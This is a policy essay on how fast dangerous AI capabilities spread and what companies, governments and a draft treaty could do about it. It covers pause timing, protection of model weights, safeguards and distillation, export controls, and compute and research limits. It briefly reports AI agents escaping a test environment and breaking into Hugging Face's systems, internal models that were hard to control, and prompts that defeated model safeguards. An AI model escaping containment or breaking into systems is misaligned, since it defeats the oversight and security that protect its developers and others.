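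But METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, and Lorica doubts that the result carries over to messier ones. Some alignment work does have clear answers, such as reducing the rate at which a model deceives its users in a standard test. Other work doesn't, such as deciding whether a system that behaves well in every test will still behave well when it becomes more powerful. If eight months of a year's safety work has clear answers and the other four months depend on human judgment, AI that makes the first part ten times as fast would cut the total to just under five months. People would also have to check the AI's work on its own alignment, because its safety is in doubt.

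The leader also chooses how to divide its AIs' work. A company afraid of losing its lead could assign most of them to building the next model, and alignment would gain little even if the AIs were equally good at alignment research.

### Reasons a leader may hurry

A leader may act too early because it does not know when its window will close. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky imagines Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stealing a copy of the leader's code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France passes it to three companies, and everybody dies. He adds that everybody also dies if the builders fear this outcome so much that they push ahead too early.

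This haste can be rational. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody steals its system, and that theft would certainly lead to catastrophe. Suppose also that its own act, if attempted now, would have a 30 per cent chance of failing disastrously. Waiting a month is worthwhile only if the extra safety work cuts the act's chance of failure to below about 22 per cent. If better security reduces the monthly chance of theft to 1 per cent, an improvement of less than one percentage point can justify the wait. Better security therefore both lengthens the real window and gives the leader a reason to use it for safety work.

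Stopping every rival might not end the time pressure. Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes a group of people who have made themselves more intelligent, using each new version of the method on a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. A majority of them can vote to launch a far more powerful AI that acts on its own goals, or to take away a member's right to vote. They intend to study the goals for a long time before launching such an AI.

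The newest and most capable members then realise that the latest method has changed their values. The others may vote them out of the project if they find out, so the newest members have a reason to persuade everyone to launch quickly with a popular set of goals that nobody has examined thoroughly. Cederborg argues that people who are skilled at giving an AI a chosen goal may not be skilled at noticing what is wrong with that goal. One published proposal, for an AI guided by a kind of parliament of everyone's idealised wishes, gave extra influence to people who value hurting others, and the flaw went unnoticed for years.

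In a simpler version, ordinary voters are in charge and a launch needs a two-thirds majority. If 70 per cent favour one set of goals but their share falls by a point a year, they have just over three years before they lose the power to act. They may prefer a risky launch now to a safer one that their opponents control.

Both scenarios are speculative, and Cederborg concedes that each added detail makes the first less likely. But they show that a leader without rivals could still run out of time. A successful pivotal act would create a second deadline, because the people in charge would have to solve alignment and choose the AI's goals before their own agreement broke down. Rules could extend that deadline, for example by protecting minorities whichever side wins. But a small team that had just taken control of the world's AI in secret would struggle to make such rules credible.

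A commenter on the essay objected that something that gains little time is not a pivotal act. Cederborg replied that removing all outside pressure drastically improves the odds, and that this meets Arbital's definition even if the group later wastes the opportunity.

### A short pause at the end

How long a leader should wait also depends on how much harm the delay does. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. People alive today have an average of 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop people from ageing and raise that average to about 1,400 years. On these numbers, launching superintelligence immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 per cent.

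Waiting can still be better than launching at once. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and let *r* be the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. Expected life is longest if the launch comes after

(1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years

or at once if this is negative. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves each year, the best delay is almost four years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 3 per cent. A leader that has only eight months would have to launch with a risk of over 30 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best delay is about seven months.

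The model has the disturbing implication that we should launch immediately if the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work reduces it by only 2 per cent a year, because most people alive today would die before waiting helped much. Anyone who also cares about future generations would reject that conclusion, but Bostrom leaves those generations' interests for later work.

Bostrom's more detailed model changes the shape of T by letting the rate of safety progress vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, and safety improves at a moderate rate. Once they have the real system, they can test it, adjust it and use its help, which produces what he calls a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years after that, and then very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly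 and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

If he is right, even a short lead is valuable. Suppose the risk starts at 40 per cent, halves in the first two months, halves again over the next ten and halves once more in the second year. The risk would be about 17 per cent after four months of safety work, 13 per cent after eight months and 5 per cent after two years. Because the risk falls gradually, the length of T depends on how much risk the leader will accept. Yudkowsky disagrees about the early gains. He expects even a breakthrough in alignment to need a minimum amount of time, and thinks that good behaviour in a weaker or restricted system may not carry over to a stronger one. In that case, the risk could appear to fall quickly while hardly changing.

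Tests would help only if the leader could wait after a bad result. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five, and one with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times out of ten, so a few passes hardly distinguish them. Repeated failures do identify a very dangerous system. The best policy is then to keep working, but a leader with only a month left to act may be unable to follow it.

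Bostrom is attracted to a pause in which the front-runner voluntarily uses up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to pause too. Pausing after reaching the capability also fits the lag formula, because an earlier pause would shorten the window. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, and it could shrink further if several companies take his advice to reach AGI quickly.

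He warns that badly designed pauses can do harm. If one comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret projects, and an exemption for national security could shift it from companies to the military. A temporary pause could also become permanent. If a pause stops large training runs but not other research, progress builds up and takes effect all at once when the pause ends. At the rates used above, two years of better methods and chips would make the same money go about eighteen times as far, so the first new models could be a dangerously large step beyond the old ones.

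Bostrom does not estimate how likely these failures are, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully, not to reject every pause. Most of the failures concern pauses imposed by governments, which can also last much longer than one company's lead. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to dangerous AI, neither would have a lead to use for a pause. Bostrom suggests that they could still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres were idle.

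## What companies and single governments can do to slow the spread

A company or government acting alone can keep a dangerous capability from others for weeks or months. Each measure it can take blocks one or two of the routes by which capability spreads, and none stops a rival with its own chips and researchers from making the same discovery.

### Telling fewer people

Under a need-to-know rule, a company shows each researcher only the part of a project they work on. Someone who gossips or moves to a competitor can then give away only a fragment of a method. If everyone who knows a whole method has a 1 per cent chance each month of passing it on, a method known to 150 people has an even chance of leaking within two weeks. With 20 people, that takes about three and a half months. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but the smaller group keeps the secret about seven times as long whatever the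 leak rate.

OpenAI's first reasoning model gives some idea of how long a company can stay ahead when it doesn't publish its method. Before the release, OpenAI told senior US officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, its employee Katrina Mulligan recalled at a conference (The Washington Times, 2025). DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores 4.3 months after the release, consistent with OpenAI's estimate. But rivals learned from the release that the method worked, so a company that also hid the result might stay ahead for longer.

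Need-to-know rules don't stop leaks from people who need the secrets for their work. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, had worked on that design at Los Alamos. The rules also make safety work harder, because a researcher who sees only one part of a system can't easily judge whether the whole is safe. If a company lets its safety staff see everything, more people are able to leak it.

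### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies the weights reduces the lag to zero. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) described 38 ways to steal them and defined five security levels, according to the attacker that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
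| 4 | Routine operations by the leading states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND thought companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies to do so. For the near term, it advised companies to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer employees access to them, and hire outsiders to try to steal them.

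Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop criminal groups, but it did not promise to stop the most capable states. This is roughly RAND's third security level. Attackers now have better tools. Two new OpenAI models have broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The network had no human defenders, but security that was adequate in 2025 may no longer be enough.

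One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Somebody might then notice a theft before it is complete. Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each the file is about 750 gigabytes. Copying it at one megabyte per second would take almost nine days. A thief who compressed the file first would need less time. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model needs at least 217 gigabytes, which would take two and a half days to copy.

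Good security only preserves the lead that a developer already has, because it does nothing to slow a follower that trains its own model.

### Selling access under safeguards

A developer that sells access to a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, ban customers and fix safeguards that fail. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models best at attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These measures restrict use of the capability while still letting the developer earn money.

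Safeguards on closed models work fairly well while they remain in place. The safety organisation SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Zhipu's earlier open model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Other closed models did worse than Claude. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers of closed models can block such prompts once they learn of them, but nobody can do the same for copies of an open model.

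Safeguards on one model lose most of their value when an equally capable model is available without them. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's open-weight model had reached the level of Anthropic's restricted one. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks, the testers did not have to modify or trick it, and each successful attack cost about $42.

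Safeguards may also limit what a rival can learn through distillation, because the rival can't copy cyberattacks that a model refuses to write. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may be an example. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The model did well on general tests but badly at hacking. In a joint British and American test, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have copied mostly answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks.

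If that is the explanation, the safeguards delayed Moonshot by only a few months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses the same base model with much more trial-and-error training, came out in October. Zhipu made an even larger jump the same way between June and August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and adds that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Training a model to be very good at programming seems to give it much of the hacking ability too, even if competitors' models refuse to answer hacking questions.

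Detecting distillation directly can't add much more delay. By the lag formula, a follower that saves threefold on compute by distilling is about six months behind, and without that saving it would be 11 months behind, so perfect detection would add five months. Detection also has to catch nearly everything before it hurts a well-organised distiller. Anthropic says its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude before that. A 95 per cent cut would have left it with 5 billion, which is still more than DeepSeek used to train its distilled Qwen models.

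### What the Mythos restriction bought

Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In its announcement, quoted by Lambert, the company wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected organisations | 0 |
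| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected users, and Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone with safeguards | 63 |
| 12 June | The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw both models | 66 |
| 1 July | Both models return | 85 |
| 14 August | Zhipu sells access to GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | 129 |
| 28 August | Zhipu publishes the weights | 143 |
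| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

OpenAI took 16 days to bring a similar model, GPT-5.5, to market. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, as the first version of Mythos Preview had. A newer version of Mythos then completed it six times and also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which GPT-5.5 could not do. After GPT-5.5's release on 23 April, Anthropic was therefore withholding only its remaining advantage over OpenAI.

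The open models took longer. GLM-5.3 arrived after a little under five months and was probably close to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent in Zhipu's own run and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent in the US government's. The two runs are not quite comparable, since Zhipu also scored GLM-5.2 three points higher than the government did. Anthropic's June model was well ahead at 78 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 148 days after Mythos 5 and matched it in AISI's tests. It completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 did so in two, but ten attempts are too few to show a difference.

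AISI concludes that the gap of four to seven months has "broadly held". The followers arrived about when one would have expected without any restriction, so there is little reason to think the restriction lengthened the lag. It may still have kept the lag from getting shorter, since distillers could have started two months earlier if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The restriction clearly changed who could use the model in the meantime.

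Anthropic used the time to help defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Companies that write widely used programs could look for flaws in them before criminals had a comparable tool. A hospital had to wait for those companies to publish updates, and then had to install them. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a gang of extortionists can.

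The wave of critical flaws in October shows that much work remained, although some of that wave came from the repair work itself. Finding a flaw early does not help much if the fix reaches users late. In the test by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 turned a Firefox fix that users had not yet received into a working attack for about $1,000. Nobody can know how the year would have gone without Project Glasswing, so its effect remains a matter of judgment. Five months was probably useful to a few large software companies but too short for most of the organisations that depend on them.

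Zhipu's own delay was much shorter, at two weeks. It held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and used the time for tests with selected security partners. Customers could already use the model through Zhipu's service, where the company could still apply safeguards. Two weeks is long enough to repair a serious flaw that a partner finds, but not long enough for thousands of organisations to install the repair. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with those models, but the events of October support some of what he said.

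Moonshot also waited, for less than two weeks, before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It first measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). AISI's results suggest that the reduction achieved little. Breaking into a network also takes other skills, such as planning and finding passwords, and Moonshot may not have reduced those. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to restore the attack-writing skill with further training.

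### Never releasing the strongest models

A company could avoid most of these problems by never releasing its strongest model. Customers couldn't misuse it, and rivals couldn't distil it or learn from a demonstration what it can do. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at both companies were debating this. Both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest of these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training.

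Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The first point is correct, because a model that pursues the wrong goal is dangerous once somebody runs it, which may be months before anyone sells it. An AI company uses its best models for research, so they run on its own network and may have access to its code and the tools used to train their successors. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

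A company that uses its best model for its own research without releasing it may also speed up its progress and widen its lead. A larger lead gives a careful company more time for safety work, but faster progress brings it to dangerous capabilities sooner. Rivals would have to guess how far ahead the company was, and fear of a hidden lead might make them hurry.

A company may not be able to afford to keep its best model internal for long, because it needs revenue to pay for the next one. If it withholds a model and a competitor sells a similar one two weeks later, it has lost sales and delayed the spread by only two weeks. Internal-only use makes more sense as an agreement among the few leading companies, or as a rule that a government imposes on all of them.

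### Export controls on chips

Governments can restrict access to advanced chips, the one ingredient of powerful AI that nobody can copy. Since October 2022 the United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. Mantell and Stewart report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. With fewer chips, a trailing developer trains models more slowly, does fewer experiments and can run fewer copies of a finished model.

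Under the lag formula, controls could lengthen a lag of 11 months to 15 if they halved the yearly growth of the followers' compute, from fourfold to twofold. Measured lags have not increased like that. In hacking, open models were six to ten months behind in 2025 and four to seven months behind in 2026, with the controls in force throughout. The gap might have been even smaller without them. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers in general is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it may be "actually widening".

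Chinese companies can get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad, and in the longer run China may make enough good chips itself. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300, which the controls cover. The controls also matter less when a developer can improve a model it already has. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench without a new base model, which would have required the kind of large training run that a chip shortage hinders most. Further training takes chips too, but Zhipu evidently had enough.

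Export controls may delay Chinese models, but they may also encourage Chinese developers to publish the models' weights, the form of release that spreads fastest, because a shortage of chips is one reason to publish weights.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for extending the American lead over China, which would give the US more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Both are good reasons, but the time available also depends on how closely American companies follow one another. OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks, and export controls don't affect that gap. More time ahead of China helps with safety only if the American companies don't use it to race each other.

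### American and Chinese measures in 2026

An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web, the framework reviews certain closed models for their ability to attack computer systems but does not cover open-weight ones. Open-weight models most need a check before release, because if the government finds a problem afterward, the developer can add a safeguard to a closed model or withdraw it, but can't do either for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

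The omission is partly due to limited reach, since the best open models are Chinese and their developers have no reason to volunteer. But American companies such as Amazon also publish weights, and the government could ask American hosts to delay making a foreign model available. For example, Zhipu published GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, and a delay there would inconvenience many users even if copies soon appeared elsewhere.

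A review before release may not slow progress, because the developer already has the model and can use it to build the next one while officials test it. The 30 days mostly postpone misuse by customers and distillation by rivals, and give the government time to warn the operators of important systems.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the government also used export control law to order the company to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) therefore calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the June order on the voluntary framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

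The withdrawal lasted 19 days. It interrupted any distillation of the two models, but rivals could resume in July, and it did not affect the training of Chinese models. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 shortly after Fable 5 went offline, and users welcomed its openness, according to PulseAugur's *Z.ai releases open-weight GLM-5.2 coding model amid government clampdown*. GLM-5.2 was months behind Fable 5 and could not replace it. But AISI lists as a benefit of open models that a provider can't change or discontinue them, which matters to customers who lost access overnight in June. Sudden withdrawals of closed models may push cautious businesses towards open ones, which no government can switch off.

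In December, Anthropic announced a narrower restriction, saying it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. According to Martin, this came after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Blocking one subject restricts honest customers much less than withdrawing a model. But it works only while the other companies with capable models do the same, and it does not bind users of open models.

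On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

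The exemption makes sense, because no licence can bring back weights that people have already downloaded, but it means the draft would do nothing about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft's effect on future models depends on how officials use the simplified licences. If they approve every application within days, Chinese capability will spread as before. But if they test each model for dangerous abilities first, China would have a check before open release that the American framework reportedly lacks.

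### The limit of stopping alone

A government could go further and halt its own developers' work on more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers add that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence, so catching up with the Americans would not necessarily mean building it.

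The six-month figure matches the measured lag because a country that stops can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. A single company that stops may have only weeks. After six months, the United States would have to resume or let another country go first. It would also have given up its lead, and with it much of its influence over what the other country did next.

mtslive's *America First* questions whether a pause would run out so quickly. If Chinese companies make progress largely by copying public American models, slowing those models might slow everybody, with no treaty required. The essay calls this speculation and asks for a measure of how much each foreign model owes to American ones. It also notes that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to improve their models internally, which would preserve their lead. That version would slow the spread of capability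 but not the approach of the danger.

The evidence only partly supports this idea. By the lag formula, a pause that also cut off copying would last about 11 months instead of six. But copying can't explain all of Zhipu's and Moonshot's progress in 2026, when both improved their models through their own large-scale trial-and-error training. American models already on sale could also still be copied during a pause, unless the government withdrew them too. And a Chinese developer that caught up would have no better model to copy, but it could still make progress with its own chips and researchers.

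## What an international agreement would have to control

An agreement among states could delay every developer at once, which no company or government can do alone. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues call the numbers in the treaty's fifteen articles best guesses. The draft is a useful example because they tried to block every route to superintelligence, including those hardest to police.

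### The coalition and its training limits

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier development happens there. They would be the first two members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the Council would track chips, inspect sites and update definitions. Its director could change a limit at once if waiting were dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

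Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow these two. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give reluctant governments a reason to join. Taiwan is a difficult case because its political status is disputed and its company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Nuclear controls offer a model, since Taiwan does not belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

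The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor the run |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Ban |

A developer who wants to train in the monitored band must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing.

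The ban would have stopped several well-known models of 2025, including DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because they do not know how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit compute because anyone can calculate it before training, while nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities that early.

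### Why inspectors can count chips but not ideas

The draft relies first on controlling chips because, unlike a new training method, they come from a few factories, carry serial numbers, draw power and give off heat.

The agreement would measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. Running efficiently, they could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years for 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore use its own chips for a training run large enough to be monitored, but not practically for one large enough to be banned.

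Each government would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and register them. Big data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving registered chips, and could destroy broken ones only under supervision, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrap.

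Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate any data centre with 10,000 H100s from its buildings and power use. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 12 days. To find clusters of this size, the coalition would depend on sales records, police work and interviews with technicians. The host government controls much of this work, and could deliberately do it badly if it wanted to cheat.

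New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Two or three companies make most of the special memory these chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but inspectors could still cover most production by watching a few dozen sites. The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because a chip is out of date within a few years while a factory keeps producing new ones.

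Inspectors must also find out what the chips are doing, since the same hardware can run an old model or train a new one. They could install cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of an operator's declared computations to see whether the results match. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so slow cables between them would make large training runs impractical but still let customers use existing models. Devices built into the chips could eventually let inspectors do much of this remotely, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions need another two to five years of development. Chips that inspectors could not check would stay switched off.

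### How a fixed limit erodes

A compute limit becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of *C* FLOP in *t* years would match a run of *C* × 3^*t* FLOP today. The last column below shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 FLOP today.

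| Years from now | What 10^24 FLOP would be worth today | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 27 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could use less than 10^22 FLOP to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today, and would not have to tell anyone.

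Today's best models may be closer to the limit than people assume. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP after about four years. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, it would take about two.

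Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. If the compute needed fell steadily, the coalition would at least notice that its limits were failing, but it might get no warning before a jump.

The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but not for long. To offset three years of progress, it would have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than one. Scher and colleagues do not want inspectors to end up policing home computers, so they propose restricting the research itself.

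### What the research limits would forbid

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, or otherwise evade the limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, modelling the climate or controlling a robot, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

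That boundary would be hard to draw. A chemist who finds a way to train a drug-discovery model on a tenth of the data may have found a way to do the same for every kind of model. The draft therefore calls for secure channels through which researchers can report accidental discoveries. The chemist could not publish the result or teach it to students, despite having acted in good faith.

Inspectors cannot track ideas directly, so they would monitor researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and keep track of where former AI researchers work. The home government could supervise the interviews. Officials could also place auditors in organisations whose work is close to forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The wider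 field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences. Inspectors could also check monitored training runs against the list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone has done forbidden research.

Whistleblowers would have legal protection and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families, and secrecy clauses in their contracts would not bind them. They would be much more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting a secret project, a project with 200 participants has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within a year, but one with ten has only about a 10 per cent chance. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. The problem gets worse as AI takes over more of the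 research, because a secret project then needs fewer people who might report it.

Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. No court has settled whether this "born secret" rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A 1951 law also lets US agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions.

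Other precedents relied on voluntary compliance, like the biologists' rules at Asilomar, or on money. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. AI researchers would be far more expensive to support, but so few work at the frontier that governments could afford it.

Cryptography, which the United States treated as a munition until 1996, is a less encouraging precedent. Like AI research, it consists of mathematics and software that companies want to sell, and the government eventually relaxed its controls. Atomic secrets were easier to keep because they had little commercial use and most of the people who knew them worked for the state.

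### Models and methods that are already out

An agreement can't recall downloaded weights. According to Scher and colleagues, by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them openly. The draft lets people keep running these models and tries only to prevent major improvements, by limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks. Zhipu and Moonshot made large gains in 2026 by further training existing models, but they have not published how much compute they used, so it is unclear whether the limit would have stopped them.

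Sixteen H100s also have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold GLM-5.3 at one byte per parameter. So even if an agreement were signed today, anyone with a legal cluster could still run a model that can build working cyberattacks. The agreement could stop such models from getting much better, but hospitals and power companies would still need to defend against the existing ones.

The draft also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once an AI could do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people run models, which would be more invasive and might not be possible. METR found that AI has probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this point is close, at least for the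 best closed models. An agreement may therefore already need stricter monitoring than the draft provides.

Training spread across many small sites is another gap. Suppose a company hides 100 groups of 16 H100s in different buildings, at a cost of about $50 million. If they worked together perfectly, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a week. Even if slow connections wasted nine tenths of their capacity, the run would take about ten weeks. This would be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But inspectors who found one group would see a legal number of chips, and would have to discover that it was working with the other 99. The ban on research into distributed training might keep such methods inefficient, but it can't remove the ones already published.

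### Enforcement

Under the draft agreement, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and ask for a challenge inspection. The accused country must open the site within 24 hours, and can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries everything the technical body learns and by forbidding members to hide from each other's satellites. Blocking an inspection would also look suspicious.

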